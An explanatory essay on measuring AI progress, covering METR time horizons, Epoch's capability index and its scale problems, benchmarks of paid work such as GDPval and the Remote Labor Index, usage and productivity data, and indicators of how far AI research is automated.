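On 20 November 2026, METR published new results for public models and extended its time-horizon chart. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) focuses on abilities that matter for automating AI research and models an index, abbreviated as MCI, alongside time horizons. The update adds tasks that are estimated to take humans much longer and tasks with more open-ended goals. Newsroom America reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially on automatically scored tasks.

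Results were worse where success depended on judgement. In one task, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and the METR researchers who graded the designs considered none of them useful. In another, models had to score philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Newer models are better at designing tests than older ones. METR rates the work of models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier its best rating was "clearly below the bar". Work can evidently pass this bar without being useful to METR's own staff. The ratings are also only ordinal, so they show that models improved over the year but cannot be used to calculate a doubling time to compare with the one for software tasks.

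METR's original chart is harder to interpret because some tasks are easier to check than others. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, and METR's original tasks also had to be checkable this way so that METR could score them automatically. The chart therefore covers the kind of work that developers can most easily train AI to do. Choosing a new research direction is hard to check, because it may take months to find out whether the choice was good. Progress on METR's software tasks is strong evidence of progress on other checkable work, but much weaker evidence of progress in research judgement.

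Expert graders can fill part of this gap, but they are slower than a scoring program and may disagree with one another. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on them. He thinks a fuller understanding will take much more work.

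## Whether equal steps on a scale mean equal progress

Epoch's index has risen in a fairly straight line, while METR's time horizons have grown exponentially. The two charts cover largely the same models, but improvement looks steady on Epoch's, while on METR's most of it seems to have happened in the last few months. The table combines them, using data that Epoch AI collected up to December 2025, with time horizons from METR's original tasks.

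| Model | ECI | Average score on METR's tasks | 50% time horizon | Doublings since GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 125.8 | 36% | 5 minutes | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130.0 | 48% | 19 minutes | 1.8 |
| o1 | 142.3 | 56% | 39 minutes | 2.9 |
| o3 | 146.8 | 65% | 91 minutes | 4.1 |
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | 70% | 137 minutes | 4.7 |

The gap from GPT-4 to o1 is 16.5 points on the index, about five times the 3.2-point gap from o3 to GPT-5. The older gap is smaller in minutes (34 against 46), but again about five times as large in doublings (2.9 against 0.6).

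Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that the two charts are essentially the same picture with a transformed vertical axis, and that neither axis is an interval scale of capability. The first half of this is close to a matter of arithmetic. Ho and colleagues fitted a formula that converts their raw capability score C into a time horizon in minutes:

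$$\text{time horizon} = e^{3.69C - 4.58}$$

It gives time horizons of 3.8 minutes for GPT-4 and 181 minutes for GPT-5, both roughly right. Adding 0.19 to C doubles the time horizon from any starting point, so when C rises linearly, the time horizon grows exponentially. On the published scale, a doubling corresponds to about 5 points, according to Epoch AI.

### How the formula fixes the size of a point

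Epoch's formula uses an S-shaped curve, called the link function, to convert benchmark percentages into distances. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a model that scores 50% is one unit above a model that scores 27%, and a model that scores 88% is two units above the one that scores 50%. A straight line with the same steepness in the middle would make those gaps 0.9 and 1.5 units. The choice of curve matters most near the top, where going from 88% to 98% is 1.9 units on the S-curve and 0.4 on the line.

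The S-curve and the line fit Ho and colleagues' data about equally well, with R² values of 0.864 and 0.868. In chess, game results helped resolve the same problem. The rating system originally assumed a normal distribution, but switched to the logistic curve because weak players beat strong ones more often than the normal distribution predicted. AI benchmarks have too few reliable results near 0% and 100% for a similar test.

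Lewis considers the choice between such curves a fairly minor problem, because any sensible curve would show much the same broad trend. The index has a correlation of about 0.97 even with the models' rank order. He is more worried by the assumption that all benchmarks have the same curve apart from difficulty and slope. There is no obvious reason why chess puzzles, science questions and coding tasks should all relate to general capability in exactly the same way.

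Without that assumption, the size of a point is undetermined. Write H for e^C and K for e^D, where D is the benchmark's difficulty. Then

$$\sigma(\alpha(C - D)) = \frac{H^{\alpha}}{H^{\alpha} + K^{\alpha}}$$

The model predicts the same scores, with the same errors, whether it uses C or H. But if C rises by equal amounts each year, H multiplies by equal factors, so the same benchmark results give a straight line when charted as C and an exponential curve when charted as H. Any other function of C that preserves order would fit equally well, provided that each benchmark's curve changes to match. Epoch's preference for C is a convention, though a reasonable one.

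The tests also change with the models, because people design benchmarks to separate the models they have now or expect soon, and stop using those that no longer do. If progress slowed but each new benchmark covered a narrower range of difficulty, scores would still rise from 20% to 80% at the usual pace. The formula should detect this by giving the new benchmarks steeper slopes, but it can do so reliably only if the curves have a common shape.

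### Why task lengths grow exponentially

METR's time horizon may have this problem too, even though it has real units. Lewis found that the logarithm of the horizon rises almost linearly with the share of tasks a model completes, so the horizon doubles with about every 6 percentage points.

If ten tasks last 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512 minutes, and a model completes every task up to some length, each further task it completes adds 10 points to its score and doubles the length it can manage. METR's tasks are also spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale of length, so steady gains in score and exponential growth in minutes are the same finding. The exponential growth is not an artefact of how METR spaced its tasks. If the tasks had lasted 50, 100 and 150 minutes, the scores would have followed a different curve, but a model that fails tasks longer than two hours would still have failed them.

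Lewis's deeper explanation concerns people. He suggests that the time someone needs for a task is roughly

$$\text{time} \approx 10^{\,\text{difficulty} - \text{ability}}$$

so each unit of difficulty multiplies the time by ten, and each unit of ability divides it by ten. Someone who knows the multiplication tables answers at once, while a child has to work the answer out. A question from a doctoral exam in mathematics might take a student hours and an educated outsider weeks of study. Research on human testing supports the general shape, since completion times tend to follow a lognormal distribution and differences in ability act as multipliers. METR's contractors were up to 18 times slower than the regular maintainers, but few people would call the maintainers 18 times as capable.

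If Lewis is right, a model that improves by equal steps of difficulty will have an exponentially growing time horizon, mostly because of how long people take to do the tasks. Nguyen and Fithian found that some doublings of task length increase the difficulty for AI much more than others, so equal steps in the logarithm of the horizon are not equal steps in difficulty either.

### From Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6

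Lewis tests whether equal numbers of minutes mean equal progress by comparing two successive models. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6, released less than three months later, reached 719 minutes. If capability were proportional to minutes, this update would have added 426 minutes of capability, more than the whole history of computing before it. The update looks much more ordinary when measured in doublings, since going from 293 to 719 minutes takes 1.3 doublings, while going from one minute to 293 takes 8.2.

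The estimate for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain, but the example doesn't depend on it. Opus 4.5 had already added more minutes than everything before Opus 4.1, with 289 minutes against 114 on METR's original tasks. Any quantity that doubles every six months gains more in the latest seven months than in all the time before.

This is an appeal to judgement, and someone who cares about how much work AI can take on might accept the odd conclusion. A similar appeal can be made against the index. By Ho and colleagues' method, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 may have been twice as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although many people had found the earlier step more impressive. They suggested that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 had made the change feel gradual, or that sparse data had distorted the older models' scores. Lewis sees no reason to expect the intervals to match people's impressions.

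### The evidence for an acceleration in 2024

Equal intervals matter most when judging whether progress has sped up. Epoch AI took 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025 and kept the 17 that each had the highest ECI to date when released. It then fitted two connected straight lines to their scores, trying 5,000 dates for the bend. The best fit put the bend at 8 April 2024. The index rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after it, 1.85 times as fast.

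A line with a bend always fits at least as well as a straight one, so Epoch also used two standard measures that penalise the extra parameters. The bent line did better on both, by factors of 13.5 and 5.7. The 90% interval runs from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold for the speed-up and from March 2023 to August 2024 for its date. The same kind of analysis dated a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons to October 2024. Epoch did not compare the bent line with a smooth exponential curve, so this is better evidence that the index sped up than that it sped up suddenly.

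In an April 2026 report, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2. It fitted each curve to the earlier part of the record and checked how well it predicted the next six months. On the first three measures, one line for reasoning models and another for all other models described the data best. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well.

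WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. Epoch points out that the benchmark allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, a setting that developers have not trained for much. The benchmark also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change could easily have gone undetected.

### Whether the tests changed instead

Commentators have treated agreement between the two main measures as confirmation. For example, *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* raises the concern that METR tests only coding, and responds by citing a similar acceleration in the ECI.

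Lewis suggests that the same distortion may affect both measures. Around 2024, benchmark designers began to produce many tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are what reasoning models do best. In Epoch's index, the benchmarks from 2024 or later have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as the older ones. METR's task set similarly combines single-step tasks with longer ones, and scores began to rise faster at about the point where models had completed the single-step tasks.

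Longer tasks should separate models more sharply than short ones. Models that get each step right 90% and 95% of the time differ by only 5 points on a single step, but on a ten-step task with no chance to correct mistakes, their success rates are 35% and 60%. METR's formula fits one curve to short and long tasks together, which can lower a model's estimated time horizon when its results improve. Editing the data so that Opus 4.6 passes all the short tasks it failed reduces its estimate by about 25%.

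The explanation also fits the exception, WeirdML, which is a single benchmark with a shallow slope and no join. But Lewis calls his case "far from conclusive", because the same pattern would appear if the benchmarks had become sharper and the formula had corrected for it properly. Old benchmarks may also have shallow slopes because most of the models tested on them score close to the maximum. Refitting the index on older and newer benchmarks separately might help, but Lewis did not try this and expects that having less data in each fit would hide any trend.

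The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because Epoch itself warns that the three measures in which it found acceleration concentrate on programming and mathematics, where programs can check the answers, and that other work may not have sped up as much. If the newer tests tilt towards reasoning, models did get better at reasoning faster than before, which is real progress in something narrower than general capability. There is fairly strong evidence that progress has accelerated in checkable work, but only weak evidence that general capability has accelerated equally. Agreement between the ECI and METR adds less to that weaker evidence than agreement between two independent measures would.

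### The case for the exponential scale

One commenter on Lewis's essay agrees that the ECI and the time horizon express the same thing in different units, but adds that linear progress on a scale like the ECI is exponential progress. The philosopher Toby Ord made a fuller argument in a comment on Jacob Hilton's *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*. In the Bradley–Terry model of contests, each player has a strength, and the odds of winning are the ratio of the players' strengths. A player of strength 2 beats a player of strength 1 two times in three. Chess ratings are logarithms of these strengths, so Ord sees steady growth in ratings as exponential growth in strength.

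Hilton applies this to METR's tasks. Imagine that a model draws n random numbers and a task draws m, and that the model succeeds if it holds the highest. All n + m numbers are equally likely to be the highest, so

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{n}{n + m}$$

If m is proportional to the task's length, doubling the length should halve the odds of success. In METR's formula, this corresponds to a slope of 1 after conversion to natural logarithms. Hilton calculated the slope for 14 models and got values from 0.71 to 1.13. On this account, saying that one model has twice the time horizon of another means that it has about twice the odds of completing any given task.

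Lewis accepts that such strengths form a ratio scale, but argues that the scale measures the odds of success. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test has 2.25 times the odds of someone who gets 4 out of 10, but nobody would say they are 2.25 times as good at mathematics. The odds also depend on how precise the contest is. If Alice is 10% more productive than Bob, an employer who can detect 1% differences will nearly always hire Alice, while one who can detect only 50% differences will often hire Bob. Alice's strength as an applicant changes a great deal between the two employers, although her work is the same. Hilton's result is therefore a good reason to chart time horizons exponentially when the question is about success on such tasks, but it does not settle which scale to use for general capability.

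Epoch AI makes a more limited claim for the ECI. It says that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as "impressive" as a rise from 140 to 150, but that other things people care about may not be linear in ECI points. It also says that a change in slope indicates faster or slower progress. That claim requires equal steps on the scale to mean equal progress, and only the shared curve supports this assumption.

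Another commenter on Lewis's essay compares this problem with the history of measuring temperature. Two kinds of thermometer can each look linear and still give different readings everywhere except the points where they were calibrated to match. Physicists eventually found a theory that resolved the discrepancy. Lewis hopes for something similar in AI but notes that the thermometer readings differed only slightly, whereas AI measures differ in the overall shape of their curves.

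### Statements that survive a change of scale

In *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, Lizka Vaintrob recommends using most benchmark scores only for loose rankings and milestones. A simple test for a statement about scores is whether it would still be true if someone stretched some parts of the scale and compressed others without changing the order of the scores.

| Statement | Stays true? |
|---|---|
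| One model is more capable than another | Yes |
| A given model was the first to reach some level | Yes |
| One developer reached that level eight months after another | Yes |
| Reaching that level now takes a third of the compute it took last year | Yes |
| One release was a bigger advance than another | No |
| Progress has doubled in speed | No |
| One model is twice as capable as another | No |

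Delays and savings in compute remain valid measures even if equal steps on the scale don't mean equal progress, because they are measured in months and FLOP at a fixed level of capability. They are often the best replacement for claims about the size of a gap. All four statements that remain valid still require an indicator that ranks models correctly, and different indicators can rank models differently. In Epoch's data, Claude Opus 4.5 is level with GPT-5 on the ECI but has twice GPT-5's time horizon.

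A sudden acceleration is a partial exception, because any smooth change of scale multiplies the slopes just before and just after a sharp bend by the same number, leaving their ratio unchanged. Only a scale with its own sharp bend at that level of capability could create or remove the bend, and that is the kind of fault Lewis suspects. A smooth change of scale can create or remove a gradual acceleration, and 17 models are too few to tell a sharp bend from a gradual one.

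Lewis also grants that people can compare some intervals by judgement. The United States is less democratic than Iceland, but it is clearly closer to Iceland than to North Korea. Similarly, the advance from GPT-2 to GPT-5 was larger than the advance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, whatever the scale.

### Money and time saved as units

Money has a true zero and equal units, and Lewis considers economic measures the least bad summary for the public. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (2026), calls revenue his favourite benchmark because it is the hardest to game. He estimates that frontier AI companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026.

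Even on a perfect ratio scale, an acceleration can mislead. Todd notes that OpenAI had been growing 3-fold to 4-fold a year and Anthropic 10-fold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic's share increased. Suppose one company earns $10 billion and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another earns $1 billion and grows 10-fold. Their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year and 4.9-fold in the second, although neither company's growth has sped up. Extrapolating a trend can also mislead. A commenter on Lewis's essay calculated that Anthropic's revenue, if it stayed on trend, would equal the rest of the world economy in about three years.

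Revenue growth is good evidence that AI has become more useful, as Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* argues. But revenue also depends on prices, competition and the supply of chips, and it may rise long after the release of the model that made a product possible.

Time saved measures work more directly, and Vaintrob counts it among the more natural units. Each hour saved counts the same anywhere on the scale. But the amount saved depends heavily on the job. METR (2026) reports that time horizons for using a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, and that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could manage only about two minutes of making coffee. Time horizons also do not convert neatly into time saved. As they rose from about one hour to five, the effect measured in METR's studies of programmers went from a slowdown of about 20% to a speed-up of about 20%, with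 many caveats.

Ranking tasks by price can also give a different order of difficulty than ranking them by time. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's chance of completing it. Revenue and hours saved are still better units than ECI points or task lengths for measuring what AI contributes to the economy, because people care about them directly. But they cannot show whether models are improving faster, since a company can save more hours with the same model by learning to use it.

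## Economic automation

Most published figures for "automation" measure something that comes before any hours saved or revenue earned. Four quantities often share the name:

| Quantity | What someone counts | A reading from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Tasks that AI could do or speed up | Over a third of surveyed Claude users expect AI to be able to do most of their work within a year |
| Test performance | Paid work that AI completes to a professional standard in a test | 15.8% of freelance projects |
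| Use | Tasks that people actually give to AI | In 49% of jobs, people have used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks |
| Outcome | Changes in output, jobs or wages | 30% more software releases from programmers who use AI |

AI may be able to do tasks that nobody uses it for, and people may use it for a lot of work without producing more of anything customers want.

### Exposure

Exposure measures start from a list of what people do at work, usually O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that divides each occupation into tasks. People or language models then rate each task. A widely used rule from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou et al., 2023) counts a task as exposed if a language model could at least halve the time it takes without loss of quality. An exposed task can still need a person, so a job can be highly exposed even if AI could do none of its tasks alone.

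In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) compared this theoretical exposure with two other measures. Observed exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that show up in people's use of Claude. Reported exposure comes from a survey of about 9,700 Claude users, who estimated how much of their work AI could do entirely on its own. Occupations with high theoretical or observed exposure also tend to have high reported exposure. Theoretical exposure is higher than reported exposure, and observed exposure is lower.

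The survey isn't representative, since about 30% of respondents work in computing and mathematics, compared with 4% of US employees. Respondents with at least 15 years in their field put AI's share about 10 percentage points lower than those in their first year did. Many said AI lacks the judgement and knowledge of context that their work requires. Exposure is therefore fairly good evidence of which jobs AI will affect first, but weak evidence of how much it will change them.

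### GDPval

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) tests whether models can produce the documents, spreadsheets and designs that professionals are paid for. It covers the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP and, within each sector, the mostly digital occupations with the highest total pay, 44 in all. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own work into 1,320 tasks, which take an expert about seven hours on average. In one, an audio technician has to draw a one-page stage plan for a touring band, showing every microphone, monitor and connection.

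For a subset of 220 tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared unlabeled work by the model and the professional. Each comparison took more than an hour. The score is the share of comparisons in which the experts rated the model's work as better or equally good. Claude Opus 4.1 led the first results, from 2025, with 47.6%. Graders agreed with one another only 71% of the time, and they could sometimes identify the source of unlabeled work because Grok referred to itself by name.

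Counting ties as successes makes 50% a slightly generous threshold for parity. If 10% of comparisons end in ties, two equally good workers would each win 45% and score 55%.

By April 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 84.9% on GDPval and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 80.3%, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026). OpenAI left GDPval out of its table of professional benchmarks when it launched GPT-6 Astra in September. Artificial Analysis still runs the tasks, but it compares models with one another rather than with professionals. In its *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, Claude Opus 5.5 leads with an Elo rating of 1866, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is fixed at 1600. By the usual Elo formula, graders would prefer Opus 5.5's work to V4.1 Flash's about 82% of the time.

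A GDPval score is also not a percentage of labour saved, because someone has to check the work. Suppose an expert tries the model first and redoes the task if the result is unusable. The expected time is

$$\text{hours} = r + (1 - p)h$$

where r is the time to check the result, p is the chance that it is usable, and h is the time the expert would need alone. For a seven-hour task with p at 85%, one hour of checking brings the total to 2.05 hours, a saving of 71%. With three hours of checking the saving falls to 42%.

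GDPval also gives models all the context they need in the request. Real workers often have to find out what the task is, talk to colleagues or use a company's own software, and the test doesn't cover any of this. Models did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues removed some of the context.

### The Remote Labor Index

The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI built a harder test from whole freelance projects, described in *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). They recruited 358 freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork and bought samples of their past work. After filtering these and adding some projects from elsewhere, they had 240, in fields such as architecture, game development and video production. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200, but a few very long projects raised the average to 28.9 hours.

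Trained evaluators compare the AI's files with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's files as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass, with no partial credit. Evaluators agreed more than 94% of the time, perhaps because most of the early failures were obvious.

In the first results, from October 2025, the best agent completed six of the 240 projects, or 2.5%. Less than eight months later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The Decoder gives Fable 5's score as 16.1%, a difference of less than one project. The newer models also ran with better supporting software, so the models account for only part of the rise. If the 240 projects were a random sample of such work, Fable 5's true rate could be from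 about 12% to 21%. These results predate GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2, so the best rate is probably higher now.

On two tests of paid work, GPT-5.5 matched or beat professionals in 84.9% of GDPval comparisons and completed 6.3% of Remote Labor Index projects. The Remote Labor Index has longer projects and more design and video work, and a project can fail because of one serious flaw. Mazeika and colleagues think GDPval mostly covers work common to many professions, such as writing and web research, which current models do well. Neither percentage is a sensible estimate of how much office work AI can do.

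Even a low automation rate can save time. By the formula above, trying Fable 5 first on a 28.9-hour project saves time on average if checking the result takes less than about 4.6 hours. This assumes that the model succeeds as often on long projects as on short ones, which is doubtful.

The Remote Labor Index leaves out projects that require contact with the client. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on both tests to go along with real usefulness. But the tasks are so well defined and self-contained that even high scores would not show that AI could take over an entire digital profession.

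### What people give to Claude

The Anthropic Economic Index measures use. For the edition of March 2026, Anthropic (2026) sampled a million conversations from a week in February, covering both its Claude.ai website and its API, the interface through which other companies' software calls the model. An automated system assigns each conversation to an O*NET task and to one of five patterns:

| Pattern | What the user does | Category |
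|---|---|---|
| Directive | Hands over a task, such as translating a document | Automation |
| Feedback loop | Hands over a task and sends back corrections | Automation |
| Task iteration | Works on something together with Claude | Augmentation |
| Validation | Asks Claude to check the user's own work | Augmentation |
| Learning | Asks for an explanation | Augmentation |

Augmentation made up 52% of Claude.ai conversations in November 2025 and 53% in February 2026, according to PPC Land. Automation is more common on the API, where Anthropic classed 77% of business use as automation in September 2025. That share had fallen sharply by February 2026, but PPC Land attributes the drop to a change in how Anthropic's index classifies workflows.

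These categories describe the form of a conversation, not its effect on jobs. Someone who asks Claude to translate a relative's letter counts as automating the task, even though they would not have hired a translator. In February, 42% of Claude.ai use was personal and another 12% was coursework, so less than half was for a job. The index still matches personal requests to occupations, which is partly why the average wage attached to a Claude.ai task fell from $49.30 to $47.90 an hour as more people asked about sports and home repairs.

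The latest edition, from June 2026, also rates how much Claude decides for itself, on a five-point scale. Sessions in Claude Code, a tool in which Claude works as an agent, scored 0.37 points higher than ordinary chats. Most of that gap came from people delegating more of the same work. A typical chat took 13 rounds to produce a blog post, while a typical Claude Code session took a single human request. The index covers only one company's products, but this is fairly good evidence that how much people delegate depends on the product as well as on the task.

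### From code to finished software

Researchers can best follow AI's effect from one stage of production to the next in software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) combined the public activity of more than 100,000 programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub with records of their AI use. They compared programmers who adopted a new AI tool with similar programmers, before and after the change. Commits (saved changes to code) rose by 40% with autocomplete, by a cumulative 140% once programmers also had interactive agents, and by 180% with agents that work on their own.

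The gains shrank at each later stage, as Demirer and colleagues report:

| Stage | Increase |
|---|---|
| Commits | 180% |
| Projects | 50% |
| Releases | 30% |
| Total use of apps in four large app stores | None found |

Programmers made 2.8 times as many commits but only 1.3 times as many releases, so each release now involves about twice as many commits. Some of the extra commits may be smaller, and some of the extra code may reach users later. The app stores had moderately more new apps, but people did not use apps more in total. Users have limited time, so a new app may just replace an old one.

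Demirer and colleagues' explanation is that people have become the bottleneck. They estimate an elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort of 0.25, where zero would mean that extra AI is useless without extra human effort. A simplified formula with this elasticity shows how strong the limit is. Let c be the amount of code and h the amount of human work on everything else, such as deciding what to build and checking it, both starting at 1:

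$$\text{output} = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}c^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}h^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

If c rises to 2.8 and h stays at 1, output rises by 24%. Even if c rises without limit, output rises by only 26%. The equal weights are an assumption, but if the true weights are close to equal, better coding tools add little output until people also do the rest of the work faster or hand it over to AI.

Anthropic's staff describe the same bottleneck. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that by August 2026, the company's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Output per person still rose, including sales per representative and the number of contracts the company processed.

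Heavier use of AI does not reliably bring larger gains. According to Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*, less experienced programmers used AI for 37% of their code and experienced programmers for 27%, but only the experienced programmers became more productive. The data end in 2024, before agents could write whole programs, so the pattern may have changed since.

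### What counts as one task

The percentage of tasks that AI has automated depends on how the work is divided into tasks and how much weight each one gets. Suppose an accounts clerk spends four hours a week entering data, four sending reminders, two filing reports and 30 settling disputes with suppliers. If AI takes over the first three, it has automated 75% of the clerk's tasks but 25% of the hours. If the list had divided disputes into calls, investigations, negotiations and records, the figure would be three tasks out of seven, or 43%, for the same job.

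Claude Code splits a programming job into many small API calls, which Anthropic's index labels as distinct tasks, so a change in the software's design can alter the mix of tasks even if people's requests stay the same. The finding that 49% of jobs have had at least a quarter of their tasks done with Claude does not distinguish rare from constant use. It is also cumulative over all editions of the index, so it would not fall if people stopped using Claude for some of those tasks.

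The automation rate gives every project equal weight, whatever its price. Half the projects in the Remote Labor Index cost $200 or less, so an agent that completed only that half would have an automation rate of 50% but would earn at most $24,000 of the $143,991 on offer, or 17%. Mazeika and colleagues therefore also calculate "autoflation", the percentage fall in the cost of completing all the projects when the client always picks the cheapest method that works. If three projects cost $100, $200 and $700, and AI can do only the first, for $5, the automation rate is 33% but autoflation is 9.5%. Of these measures, autoflation is the closest to an economic effect, though it leaves out the client's cost of checking whether the AI's work is good enough.

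### From task shares to the whole economy

Economists often estimate the effect of a technology on the whole economy with a shortcut known as Hulten's theorem:

$$\text{productivity gain} \approx \text{share of costs affected} \times \text{saving on those costs}$$

The 44 occupations in GDPval earn about $3 trillion a year, roughly a tenth of US GDP. Suppose half of that pay is for tasks like those in the test, companies use AI for a third of those tasks, and AI saves 30% of the cost each time. The gain is

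$$0.10 \times \tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{1}{3} \times 0.30 = 0.005$$

or 0.5% of GDP, about $150 billion a year. Spread over five years, it would add 0.1 percentage points to annual growth. Someone who multiplied GPT-5.5's score of 84.9% by the same tenth of GDP would get 8.5%, which is 17 times as much. That calculation assumes that companies use AI for everything these occupations do and that its work costs nothing to produce or check.

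The shortcut works for small changes. With large ones, the work that AI does not affect limits the total gain, much as human effort limits software releases. If AI did a tenth of the economy's work for free and people did the rest as before, output per unit of cost would rise by a factor of 1/0.9, or about 11%.

The shortcut also leaves out work that does not exist yet. Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future* divides each job into tasks that AI leaves unchanged, assists with, takes over or creates. The tasks AI creates have no share of costs today, so any estimate based on current shares counts them as zero. Scientific discoveries, including faster progress in AI research, could matter far more than savings on existing tasks. A small result from the formula is therefore better evidence about the next few years than about the next few decades.

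### Productivity and jobs

The example's effect of 0.1 points a year would be too small to detect in national productivity figures, and even half a point would be hard to separate from ordinary variation. Output statistics also miss most of the value of personal use, because people don't sell the recipes and advice they get from a chatbot. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy, which makes productivity a late indicator as well as a noisy one.

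Job figures are just as hard to interpret. Any count of layoffs due to AI relies on the reasons companies give, and a company may prefer to blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway. Such a count also misses jobs that companies never fill. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), which draws on interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude, reports few layoffs but reduced hiring. Anthropic has also been hiring a smaller share of junior technical staff.

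Employers don't usually record the hires they decide not to make, so analysts have to compare actual employment with an estimate of what it would have been without automation, such as a continuation of the pre-pandemic trend. The size of any gap depends on the trend line used, and interest rates or a correction after heavy pandemic hiring could explain part of it.

Comparing occupations that are more and less exposed to AI controls for causes that affect all jobs equally, but not for causes that mainly affect exposed jobs. For example, programmers are among the most exposed workers, so a fall in technology hiring for any reason would look like an effect of AI. Records of which companies adopted AI, and when, would allow a stronger test, because researchers could compare similar jobs at companies that adopted it early and late.

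## How much of AI research AI does

Analysts track AI's effect on AI research separately from its effect on other jobs because AI research affects every other indicator. If AI speeds up AI research, better models arrive sooner, and those models may speed up the research again. Benchmark scores, task lengths and training efficiency could then all improve faster, and forecasts that extend past trends would underestimate progress.

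*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes indicators for tracking how far AI has automated AI research and development (R&D). It defines automation as any use of AI to carry out part of this work, such as suggesting ideas, writing code, running experiments or analysing results. It tracks the extent of automation separately from the pace of AI progress, because automating a large share of the work may speed up progress only slightly.

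### Share of the work and speed of the whole

Suppose a research project takes ten weeks, with eight weeks for writing code and running analyses and two for choosing the question and checking the results. If AI does the eight weeks' work instantly, the project still takes two weeks. AI now does 80% of the work, and the project is five times as fast. The general formula, known in computing as Amdahl's law, is

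$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1 - p) + p/s}$$

where p is the share of the original working time that AI takes over, and s is how many times faster AI does that part.

| Share of original time that AI takes over | AI is twice as fast | AI is ten times as fast | AI is instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3× | 1.8× | 2× |
| 80% | 1.7× | 3.6× | 5× |
| 95% | 1.9× | 6.9× | 20× |
| 99% | 2.0× | 9.2× | 100× |

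If AI does its share of the work instantly, raising that share from 80% to 95% quadruples the speed of research. Chan and colleagues describe an extreme case in which AI does nearly everything, but progress is still limited by how quickly people set the direction of research. Automating that last activity could speed up progress dramatically while barely changing the indicators.

The formula requires shares of time, but published figures are often shares of something else. If researchers used to spend 30% of their time writing code, an AI that wrote all of it instantly would make them only 1.4 times as fast. Computing power can also limit the speedup, because an experiment that needs a thousand chips for a week takes a week whether a person or an AI designed it.

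AI also does work that people would otherwise have skipped. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors in Anthropic's API a thousandfold, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. Nobody would have spent that long on them, so the fixes increased AI's share of the work without speeding up the next model by four years.

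### Indicators of research automation

Chan and colleagues propose 14 indicators, several of which concern human oversight. These seven concern the extent and pace of automation:

| Indicator | Possible sign of more automation | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Research evaluations | Models get better at tasks such as replicating papers and picking ideas to test | Most tests cover software engineering and have clearer goals than real research |
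| Controlled comparisons | AI alone does better than people or mixed teams | The result depends on the tasks and on how skilled the people are |
| Staff surveys | Researchers report larger speed-ups | Impressions may not match output |
| Researchers' time | Time moves from writing code to directing and reviewing AI | A change in company priorities can have the same effect |
| Headcount | Fewer researchers do the work | Funding and the job market also affect hiring |
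| Distribution of compute | A company's own AI agents use more compute relative to its customers | Customer demand and efficiency also change the split |
| Capital share | Compute takes up more of the R&D budget | Chips may have become dearer, or training runs larger |

Only the first two can give much warning, because they test what AI could do before a company relies on it. The others mostly record automation that has already happened.

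If teams of people and AI beat AI working alone in a controlled comparison, people still add something, but what they add depends on the rules of the experiment. The result suggests that checking the AI's work is still worthwhile if that is mainly what the people did, but it provides no evidence about checking if they worked on separate parts of the task.

Research headcount may rise rather than fall as AI does more of the work. As long as some steps need a person, AI that speeds up all the other steps makes each researcher more valuable, so a company may hire more researchers until shortly before it needs very few.

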